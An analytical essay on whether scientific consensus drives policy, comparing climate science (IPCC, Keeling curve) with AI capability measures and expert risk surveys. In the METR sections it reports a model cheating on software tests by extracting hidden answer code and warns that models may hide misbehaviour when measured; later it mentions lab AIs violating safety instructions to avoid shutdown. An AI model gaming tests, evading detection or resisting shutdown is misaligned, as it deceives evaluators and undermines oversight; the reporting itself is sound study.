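The programme's latest warming projection is worse than its previous one. bianet's *Holding climate science hostage* (2026), an opinion piece by a long-time IPCC participant, gives the new figures as 2.6°C if all pledges are kept and about 2.8°C under existing policies. It attributes the worsening to the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to revised estimates of past emissions. AP's *US is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026) also attributes much of the change to the United States.

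### Telling people that scientists agree

Scientific agreement might also influence governments through voters. If people learn that nearly all climate scientists blame human activity for the warming, they may worry more and then demand action. Researchers can test this directly by showing the message to some people and not to others.

Earlier experiments in the United States found that telling people about the scientific consensus on climate change strengthened their beliefs, worry and support for public action. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) tested such messages on 10,527 people recruited online, following a plan registered in advance. These were convenience samples (people the researchers could readily reach), so they do not represent whole populations. One message said that scientists agree human-caused climate change is real, and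 a second added that they agree it is a crisis.

The researchers measured effects in *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of answers within a group. The first message reduced misperceptions of what scientists think by 0.47. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person who read the message had a more accurate view than about 68% of those who did not. The message changed people's own beliefs and worry only slightly, by about 0.1 or less, which places the average reader above no more than about 54% of the others. It had no direct effect on support for public action, and the addition about a crisis made no difference.

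"Direct" matters because, in theory, the message works in two steps: learning of the agreement changes what people believe, and the change in belief then raises their support. Some of the effect is lost at each step. If an effect of 0.1 on belief passed on half its strength, support would rise by 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the main result runs from 0.41 to 0.52, so the study could measure an effect only to within about 0.05 either way. It could have missed a real indirect effect of that size, but such an effect would also be too small to change many votes.

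*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* found that messages about the consensus worked best on people who had not heard them before or had the most mistaken ideas, including people on the political right and those with little trust in climate scientists. Pielke had warned that scientists invite attacks on their data when they claim it dictates a policy. These messages stated only what scientists believe about the climate, and they did not drive the sceptical audience further away.

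The experiment gives little support to the idea that consensus leads governments to act mainly by persuading the public, though it tested only one short on-screen message, which can't reproduce the effect of thirty years of reports and news coverage. In the cases where the IPCC's influence is easiest to trace, its readers were negotiators, judges and civil servants.

### The American withdrawal

In January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the United States out of 66 international organisations and treaties, including the IPCC and the 1992 climate convention (Federal Register, *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties*, 2026). The convention has a formal withdrawal procedure, and OKdiario's *EEUU dejará la Convención Climática de la ONU en febrero de 2027* reports that the UN has received the American notice, which takes effect on 27 February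 2027.

The IPCC has no procedure for leaving, because any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may take part. A government that wants to leave stops attending, as the United States did in 2025, when it missed a plenary session for the first time since 1988. The US government also nominated no authors for the seventh assessment. Carbon Brief still counts 55 authors from American institutions, all nominated by other bodies, and American universities and charities have raised money for their travel.

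The money will be harder to replace. The United States had given about $67 million since the IPCC was founded. That was around 30% of all voluntary contributions and more than four times as much as the European Union, the next-largest direct contributor, had given. Other countries filled the gap when Trump's first administration cut its payments in 2017, and they may do so again.

Pielke, who has criticised much of climate politics, thinks the withdrawal is a mistake even by the administration's own standards. He says the United States helped create the IPCC partly to resist exaggerated claims, and that a strong IPCC still serves that purpose. American delegates will also have no say over the wording of the next summaries, which other governments will keep citing.

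### The repeal of the endangerment finding

On 12 February 2026 the EPA repealed the endangerment finding and all federal greenhouse gas standards for vehicles. Mondaq describes the agency's reasons as primarily legal. The EPA now says the Clean Air Act gives it no authority to set vehicle standards in response to global climate change, and it cites Supreme Court decisions from 2022 and 2024 that narrowed the powers of federal agencies. Under that reading, the EPA would lack this authority however firmly scientists agreed about the danger.

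The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026) finds these arguments weak, although its author thinks the Supreme Court misread the act in 2007 and once drafted a brief saying so. The court ruled that the act covers greenhouse gases, and it rarely reverses its own reading of a statute. In the 2024 decision, Chief Justice John Roberts also expressly left earlier rulings of this kind in place. The article argues that if the court misread the act, Congress should correct the error.

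Seventeen health and environmental groups sued six days after the repeal. A coalition that included 24 states and 10 cities filed a second suit in March. Nilsen (2026), in *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate*, quotes a lawyer for an environmental group who expects the litigation to take a few years. All five justices who formed the majority in 2007 have left the Supreme Court, while three of the four dissenters remain and three more conservatives have joined them. If the Supreme Court sided with the administration, only Congress could restore the EPA's authority. By mid-August the appeals court had not scheduled arguments on the substance of the case, according to *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), an article on the blog Watts Up With That?, which is hostile to climate regulation.

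Trump could stop cooperating with the IPCC by signing a memorandum, but to remove a scientific finding from American regulation, his administration had to write a new rule, publish its reasons and defend them in court, where it could still lose. By then the finding had lasted just over sixteen years, longer than many climate pledges, because Congress had required regulators to act on such findings.

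### The quarrel over the next report's date

The IPCC's seventh assessment will consist of three main reports, covering the physical science, impacts and adaptation, and ways to reduce emissions. Governments have still not agreed when to publish them. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the physical science group, told Reuters that such timetables usually take "a matter of minutes" to agree. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa reports that governments failed to agree on one for the sixth time in a row.

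The governments disagree about the schedule because the second global stocktake ends at the UN climate conference in late 2028. European and small island states, among others, want all three reports ready by then. Asianet Newsable's *Deadlock Over Climate Science Schedule Raises Fresh Questions* (2026) lists Saudi Arabia, India, Russia, Iran, Iraq, Algeria, Syria and Belarus among the countries that want the second and third reports in 2029.

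Supporters of a later date say that a rushed process would exclude scientists from poorer countries, who have less time for unpaid work and less money to publish the studies that the IPCC assesses. Joyce Kimutai, who represents Kenya, makes this argument, and Kenya is not a major oil producer. Russia's economy ministry also says that timing the science to suit a negotiation threatens the IPCC's independence. Opponents of the later date suspect stalling. AFP's *IPCC Urges End To Deadlock Over Climate Science Reports* (2026) quotes a letter in which ministers from 35 countries criticised "those whose entrenched interests are at odds with reducing greenhouse gases". Developing countries are divided. The group of least developed countries objects to the delay, and Zambia thinks that safeguards, such as avoiding overlapping reviews, could make the earlier date fair.

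*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists the four timetables that remained at the end of the October meeting.

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Reducing emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

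The physical science report comes out by May 2028 under every option. The governments are fighting over when to release the reports on damage and remedies, which bear most directly on who should pay and who should cut emissions. Bomzan also notes that the technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028. Even on the fastest schedule, the reports on damage and remedies would miss that phase and be ready only for the political negotiation that follows.

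The October meeting also ended without a budget, leaving the IPCC without the authority it needed to keep working in 2027. Governments agreed on a budget at an online meeting on 4 December but postponed talks on the timetable until a meeting in Singapore in March. Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026) reports that the IPCC's chair, Jim Skea, sees the deal as an encouraging sign of resilience. Vautard called the IPCC's announcement "misleading", saying the work will continue only under very difficult conditions.

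The nearly three-year dispute over the report's date threatens the IPCC's influence, but it is also indirect evidence of that influence. Governments would be unlikely to argue for so long about a document they considered harmless. Either some of them expect the reports to strengthen demands for deeper emissions cuts, or they fear that others will use the reports that way.

### Which readings of "prerequisite" survive

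Governments signed the 1992 convention and opened the Kyoto talks before the IPCC said that humans had already warmed the planet, so they did not need scientific agreement on that point to act. They may still have needed agreement that more carbon dioxide would bring warming. Scientists agreed on this by 1990, and there is no earlier climate treaty to show that governments could have acted without that agreement. The energy-saving policies of the 1970s reduced emissions without help from climate science, but governments adopted them only because they also saved oil.

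The climate record is much stronger evidence against the claim that scientific agreement is enough to produce action. President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol and kept to his decision after his own advisers had confirmed the science. The EPA repealed the endangerment finding mainly on legal grounds.

The record supports the claim that scientific agreement helps, most clearly when someone already had a decision to make and lacked a particular fact. Kyoto's negotiators needed an exchange rate between gases, the Dutch judges needed a percentage, and the British ministers needed a date. In each case, a law or a negotiation had created the need before the scientists met it. This suggests that assessments help more when they answer specific questions than when they only establish that a danger is real, and that writing laws that require such answers may matter as much as writing the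 assessments.

The climate record gives two reasons for governments not to wait for scientific agreement before acting. First, because governments signed a loose convention early, they already had a treaty they could use to respond to later findings. A government that had waited for proof of human influence would have had nothing ready when the proof came. Second, as the timetable dispute showed, once governments accept that stronger action should follow the next assessment, those that want less action have a motive to delay the assessment, and a few of them can do so in a body that decides by consensus.

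## Whether AI has a measurement as steady as the Keeling curve

Governments can delay an IPCC report, but they have never had to approve the carbon dioxide readings from Mauna Loa, which NOAA and Scripps publish as they come in. If AI had its own Keeling curve, one number that anyone could watch rise, governments might not have to wait for a panel to warn them. The best-known candidate is a chart from METR, a non-profit with about 30 staff who test AI models. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* reports that AI researchers and Wall Street investors study the chart closely, and that companies compete for higher scores on it.

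### What the Keeling curve settled

Before 1958, a scientist could reasonably believe that the oceans were absorbing nearly all the carbon dioxide from coal and oil. The British engineer Guy Callendar had argued in 1938 that the gas was building up in the air, but he relied on scattered old measurements that others distrusted. After several years of Keeling's readings, scientists stopped arguing about whether carbon dioxide was accumulating and began asking how far it would rise and what effects it would have.

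In 1965 the US President's Science Advisory Committee used Keeling's data in a report on pollution, *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*. Keeling belonged to the panel that wrote its appendix on carbon dioxide. The panel projected that carbon dioxide would rise about 25% by 2000, which it thought might cause "measurable and perhaps marked" changes in climate. The remedy it discussed was scattering reflective particles over the oceans to send more sunlight back into space. It did not propose burning less fuel. The data had reached the president's advisers within seven years of the first measurements, but no limit on emissions followed.

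The record had nearly ended by then. In early 1964, budget cuts stopped the measurements at Mauna Loa for about three months, leaving a gap in the data. Long-term monitoring is hard to fund because each new reading is usually close to what people expect.

The curve also records only a cause of warming, so scientists needed thermometers to show whether the planet was warming. Between 1959 and 1975, carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa rose by nearly 5%, but the average temperature at the Earth's surface hardly changed, partly because particles from industrial pollution were reflecting sunlight.

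### Five tests for a warning measure

This history suggests five tests for a measure meant to warn governments. Its definition should stay fixed, so that readings from different decades can be compared. Its calibration should be stable, so that a change of instrument is not mistaken for a change in the world. The people who take the readings should be independent of the party they measure. Scientists should know how the quantity is linked to harm. Finally, the measure should be able to keep rising for as long as the danger grows.

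Carbon dioxide does well on most of these. Its definition and calibration have stayed consistent. Scientists can sample the air and publish the results without an oil company's permission, and their instruments could still measure the concentration if it doubled. The link to harm was the weak point for a long time. The top of the Charney panel's range for the warming from doubled carbon dioxide was three times the bottom, although physics had already established that the planet would warm.

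Governments can act without a measure that passes every test, as they did on ozone, and a flawed measure can still be useful to people who know where it fails.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. METR starts with tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do most of these tasks as quickly as they can, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow worker. If two people take 2 hours and 8 hours, the ordinary average is 5 hours and the geometric mean is 4. An AI model attempts each task several times, and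 each attempt passes or fails.

Models usually succeed more often at short tasks than at long ones, and METR fits an S-shaped "logistic" curve to this pattern. In a March note on its statistics, METR (2026) gives a formula for the chance *p* that a model completes a task that takes a person time *t*. In a slightly rearranged form it is

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The number *β* sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the values of *h* and *β* that make the model's actual passes and failures most likely.

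For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR put *h* at about 12 hours. The 80% horizon was a little over an hour, which implies a *β* of about 0.6. With those values, the curve puts the model's chance of success at 98% for a one-minute task, 50% for a 12-hour task and 40% for a 24-hour task.

The 12-hour horizon describes how much human labour a task requires. In a January note, METR (2026) says that readers often mistake it for how long the model works unattended. Models usually finish much faster than people do. The human times also come from people who are new to the project, so METR advises readers to think of a new employee or a freelancer, not someone who already knows the work.

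### How far the estimates move

The human times serve the same purpose as Keeling's reference gases but are much less exact. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. In January METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. It had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

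The longest tasks matter most for the newest models, because METR can find the point where a model starts to fail only if the model fails often enough. Only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, and none takes more than 30. If *β* is 0.6, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete an average of 2.3 out of five 16-hour tasks, and a model with a 24-hour horizon would complete 2.8, a difference of half a task. Since May 2026, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is below 16 hours, yet the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives its confidence interval as 5 to 66 hours.

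METR also corrected an error in its own software in March 2026. The software had penalised steep curves, which made every curve slightly too shallow and overstated the task length at which strong models succeed half the time. The correction cut recent models' time horizons by up to 20%.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June, has the widest range of horizon estimates. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the horizon ranges from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treats the cheating, and that METR considers none of these estimates reliable.

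Errors in hours and errors in parts per million can be compared by converting each into the time the trend takes to grow by that amount. If horizons double every four months, a change by a factor of *r* equals 4 × log₂ *r* months of growth. For Mauna Loa, the table uses the average rise since 1990, 2.1 ppm a year.

| Source of the difference | Size | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|
| Scripps and NOAA records at Mauna Loa | 0.07 ppm | 0.4 months |
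| METR's March 2026 correction | up to 20% lower | 1.3 months |
| Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success (Opus 4.6) | 12 hours to 9 | 1.7 months |
| Allowing for errors in the human times (METR's rough estimate) | about 30% lower | 2.1 months |
| Enlarging the task set (GPT-5) | 138 minutes to 214 | 2.5 months |
| Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public (Opus 4.6) | 12 hours to 7.2 | 3 months |
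| Confidence interval (Opus 4.6) | 5 to 66 hours | 15 months |
| Treatment of cheating (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 11.3 to over 270 hours | over 18 months |

The highest and lowest figures for GPT-5.6 Sol differ by a factor of about 24, while the two Mauna Loa records differ by less than 0.02% of the CO2 level, or about 12 days of growth.

The correction to Keeling's record in the early 1970s was as large as two or three years of growth at the time, but the corrected record still showed CO2 rising from year to year. METR's revisions have affected models differently. The enlarged task set lowered the estimate for one version of GPT-4 by 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper and shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131.

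METR recalculated time horizons for only 14 of the 33 models it had measured earlier, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the others. Scripps could compare a new gas cylinder with an old one, but outsiders can't retest a model after its developer has withdrawn it.

### Tests that run out

Most AI tests have a maximum score. Once models get close to it, researchers call the test saturated and look for a harder one. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that scores on the two tests aren't comparable, so the trend line breaks. Some tests also have errors in their answer keys or reject correct solutions.

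METR measures difficulty in human time partly to get around this, since an hour means the same thing on any test. But it still needs tasks that models fail. METR published its first set of tasks in March 2025 and the enlarged set on 29 January 2026. METR (2026) already called the enlarged set "nearly saturated" in its progress report for February. The warning about figures above 16 hours followed on 8 May.

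METR released another version in November. It adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a story in *MIT Technology Review*. Some of the models' abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models remained weaker at work that requires judgement than at coding. For example, METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the results useful. On the same day, METR published a post by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

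Someone can always write a harder test. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced a benchmark covering eleven fields, including chip design, law and biology, on which the best model scored 12%. Scores have plenty of room to rise, but there are no earlier ones to compare them with.

A measure in money might last longer because it has no upper limit. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes METR's "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement. METR tried it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and six AI models had horizons between $0 and $3,300. However, METR estimated the human cost from interviews with two contestants and an AI model's guesses, so the calibration is rough.

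The research group Epoch AI tries to maintain a single scale as the tests change. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks. A statistical method uses these scores to estimate how hard each test is and how capable each model is. Some models take both an old test and its replacement, and their scores connect the two, much as comparisons between cylinders connect the early Mauna Loa readings to the recent ones.

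The index depends on which tests Epoch includes. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Epoch's Jaeho Lee reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 points to 164. On software tests alone, Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Unlike the Keeling curve, which tracks a single gas, a measure of AI capability combines different abilities, and someone has to choose how much each one counts.

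Researchers also have to decide what counts as part of the model. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with one set of supporting software and 62.7% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles.

### Who controls the readings

Unlike the air sampled for the Keeling curve, an AI model may behave differently when someone measures it. METR found the cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol partly reassuring because it was so easy to see. It warned that if later models show much less misbehavior, they may have learned to avoid detection. A fall in detected cheating could therefore mean that models have become safer or that they hide more, and testers would need other evidence to tell which.

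Companies also influence what outsiders can measure and publish. METR's money comes mainly from private philanthropies, though AI companies give it free computing credits. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol because METR had received sensitive information. When METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 without payment in September, Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

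A larger investigation that autumn shows how this puts readers at a disadvantage. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. The main result, published on 5 November, was that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that the scores included those of three internal models better than any the public had seen.

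METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, because it could help competitors. METR acknowledged that the public would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. At Mauna Loa, by contrast, anyone can download the readings and recalculate the averages. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR also cautioned that the index may exaggerate the improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to verify, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

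### Do the measures agree?

A defender of these measures can reply that exact readings aren't needed to show a trend this steep. METR's estimate rose from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. That is a factor of about 200, or one doubling every 4.6 months. The interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 hours, which would imply a doubling time of 5.5 months, to 66 hours, which would imply 3.5 months. The pace of growth is therefore much less uncertain than the thirteenfold range for Opus 4.6, and it is rapid at every value in the interval.

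Other measures show a similar trend. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, mathematics contests and programming, all doubling every two to six months. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* describes a rule of thumb that five points on the Epoch index correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 about thirteen months later. By that rule, the horizon doubled just over three times, or about once every four months.

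METR has also compared models on a single fixed task. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which researchers randomly gave participants either Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and asked them to make a program run faster. People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that the others reached in eight. The design resembles Keeling's use of a reference gas, because both compare an unknown with a known standard under the same conditions. One pilot on one task can't establish a trend, though, and the method works only while the older model remains available.

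The agreement between the measures is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them share a bias that tends to make them agree. They use tasks that a computer can mark, and developers have improved their models fastest on these tasks because a training program can reward every correct answer automatically.

Naam tests the benchmarks against records of real work at OpenAI and Google. After adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he finds that models reached 80% success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based on the Epoch index are 41 and 33 times longer. Some of this gap is expected, because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold adjustment leaves a gap of three or four times. Naam also thinks the gap is growing. If so, the benchmarks overstate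 both how useful AI is and how fast it is becoming more useful.

Even if growth is rapid, governments would still have to work out how much danger it brings. The IPCC can estimate the warming from each additional 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, but nobody has a comparable estimate of the danger from each additional hour of time horizon. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the chart is almost no guide to whether AI will replace workers or threaten lives, because the tasks are so artificial. For instance, they involve no cooperation or competition with others, and few of them penalize mistakes. METR itself warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate every job.

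Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that the chart covers only software and that 50% is a low bar for reliability. This is a good reason not to expect such a model to replace an engineer, but it is less reassuring about misuse. If an attack on a computer network works only 5% of the time, attempts are independent, and failed attempts have no consequences, an attacker who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

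### Compute, incidents and safeguards

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to build a model, and its definition is nearly as firm as that of carbon dioxide. For a language model, it is roughly six times the number of adjustable values in the model multiplied by the number of word fragments in the training text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion such values and was trained on about 15.6 trillion fragments, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations. The scale has no upper limit. The European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 operations to help decide which models face extra duties.

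But companies often keep these numbers secret, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same compute. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic, so a government that watched only training compute would have missed the acceleration. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of it. If they are right, governments should also count the compute that companies use for experiments.

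According to thezvi's weekly newsletter *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed a different figure, perplexity, which measures a model's uncertainty about the next word in a text. A perplexity of 10 is equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely words. In late 2026 OpenAI published its models' past perplexity figures, asked other companies to do the same, and suggested using perplexity to judge the pace of progress. Perplexity changes gradually and has no pass mark. But companies would have to test on the same text to make their figures comparable, and perplexity can only fall so far because no model can predict every word. It also leaves out whatever a model learns in later stages of training.

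Incident counts record harm directly, unlike capability tests, but they rise only after some of the harm has happened. They also depend on who reports, so a law that makes reporting compulsory will raise the count even if nothing else changes. Wider use will raise it too. If incidents double while use triples, the risk per use has fallen by a third. A clean record proves little about the risk of rare disasters. At the usual 95% confidence level, *Challenger*'s nine successful flights were compatible with a failure rate as high as 28% per flight.

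Safeguard tests measure how much skilled effort it takes to make a model give forbidden help, such as instructions for a weapon. This effort is a closer measure of potential harm than a time horizon is, because a capable model that reliably refuses is less useful to a criminal than one that complies. But the result depends on the testers as well as the model. Experts may need more than twenty hours to break a model's safeguards in January, but less than an hour to break the same model's in June, after someone publishes a new trick. Testers could reuse an old set of attacks to keep the measure constant, but developers would soon train their models to resist those attacks. The tests also provide little reassurance about models that anyone can download, since users can remove the safeguards.

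A safeguard test could still trigger an if-then commitment. A regulator deciding whether a company may release a model this month needs a test that is accurate now. The regulator can replace the test next year without losing anything the decision depends on.

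## How far AI experts agree about the risks

Measuring what an AI system can do does not yet show how much harm it will cause, so governments rely heavily on expert judgement. Experts can agree about what has been observed, what causes it, or what will happen next. Climate scientists, for example, can agree that the planet has warmed and that human emissions are the cause, yet disagree about how much damage will follow over the next century.

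AI researchers can accept the same test result and still disagree about the risk it implies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that in laboratory tests, AI systems have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down. One researcher might attribute this to a goal the system acquired in training, and another to a badly worded test. Even if they agreed on the cause, they could still disagree about whether a future system would do the same outside the laboratory.

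### What the 97% figure measures

The best-known figure for scientific consensus, 97%, concerns the cause of global warming. In a 2013 paper, John Cook and colleagues read the abstracts of 11,944 climate papers from 1991 to 2011. About 33% of the abstracts endorsed the view that humans are causing warming, 1% rejected it or were unsure, and 66% took no position. They excluded the last group, and 97% of the remaining abstracts endorsed that view.

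Critics objected that Cook's team left out two thirds of the papers, but researchers rarely use an abstract to restate what their readers already accept. The team also asked authors to rate their own full papers and again got 97%. In 2021 Mark Lynas and colleagues checked a random sample of 3,000 from more than 88,000 newer papers and found doubt about the human cause of climate change in four of them.

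None of these researchers asked how likely climate change is to end in catastrophe, but people who survey AI researchers mostly ask that kind of question about AI. Anyone who contrasts "97% of climate scientists agree" with the wide spread of AI risk estimates is therefore comparing agreement about a cause with agreement about a forecast. Experts in almost any field would look more divided on the forecast.

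### What AI researchers told AI Impacts

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round of a survey the research group has run since 2016. The group collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. According to the Hungarian press report *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (Portfolio, 2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake.

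In its most quoted question, AI Impacts asked researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

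The doubling of the median overstates how much opinion changed. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the next. If two more researchers in every hundred had answered below 10%, the combined median would also have been below 10%.

The low response rate is a bigger problem. Half of the sample put the risk at 10% or more. The true share would be about a third if these researchers were twice as likely to reply as the others, and about two thirds if they were half as likely. AI Impacts also thinks its sample probably has too few researchers from the leading companies, which now publish less in these venues.

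Respondents disagreed about the size of the risk, with a lower quartile of 1% and an upper quartile of 25%, but 72% wanted more research on AI safety. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, cites the quartiles and concludes that "the field can't agree on anything", which overstates the disagreement. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that in the 2023 round, 68% of researchers thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

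Researchers agreed much less about how fast AI should develop. When asked which global pace would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose a faster one, 29% the current one and 34% a slower one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys asked different questions, so the higher figure does not establish that opinion has shifted.

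### How much the wording matters

The same survey shows how much an answer can depend on the question. AI Impacts asked researchers when machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, and their answers gave 2042. It also asked when every occupation could be automated, and their answers gave 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates should be close, and AI Impacts does not know why they are 56 years apart.

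Surveys also give a different impression when they ask about priorities rather than probabilities. When another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open-ended question about their main concern, only 3% named existential risk. Portfolio points out that this doesn't contradict the AI Impacts figures. A person can think a disaster has a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud or surveillance.

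Individual scientists' estimates are even harder to compare. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable, and added that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, 2026). *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports higher figures from Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk of an AI catastrophe, and they were divided, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

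| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts respondents | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | Median 10% |
| Nordic researchers and experts | Extinction or a comparable loss of control over the future | 2050 | From "low" to 60–80%; some said nobody knows enough to estimate it |
| Hinton | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | 10% |
| Irving | Human extinction | None stated | About 50% |
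| Williams (as reported) | Human extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |

Hinton's 10% in a decade is the same number as the survey median but could describe a much greater danger. If the risk stayed the same every year, it would add up to about 54% by 2100. Other experts give no number. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". One reader could take "meaningful risk" to mean 2% and another 30%.

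Williams's estimate, unlike the others, assumes that governments and companies do nothing. One of Hanania's readers points out that some optimists may give low estimates because they expect governments to restrict AI, in which case their estimates are no argument against restricting it. Climate scientists deal with this problem by making separate projections for different emissions paths, so readers can see how the climate would change under each policy. In most AI surveys, respondents instead give a single figure that combines forecasts about technology and politics.

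An estimate can also spread without new evidence. For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), researchers put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The models were trained on human writing, including reports of earlier surveys, so their answer isn't independent support for the human estimate. Some of the human respondents may also have picked up the figure from such reports.

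A joint statement also doesn't show how common a view is. In September 2026 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio published a paper with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others. Agreement between people from rival companies is notable, but authors choose co-authors who share their views.

### A debate that changed few minds

If experts disagree only because they have not heard each other's arguments, a long discussion should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, tested this in 2023 by bringing 22 people together for about eight weeks (Rosenberg and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The participants concerned about AI risk were all specialists, while most of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

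By the end, neither group had moved far towards the other. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Both expected very powerful AI this century but disagreed about what it would do. Their estimates were closer when the question covered a longer period and more kinds of harm. For severe harm from AI within the next thousand years, including major falls in population or well-being, the concerned group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%.

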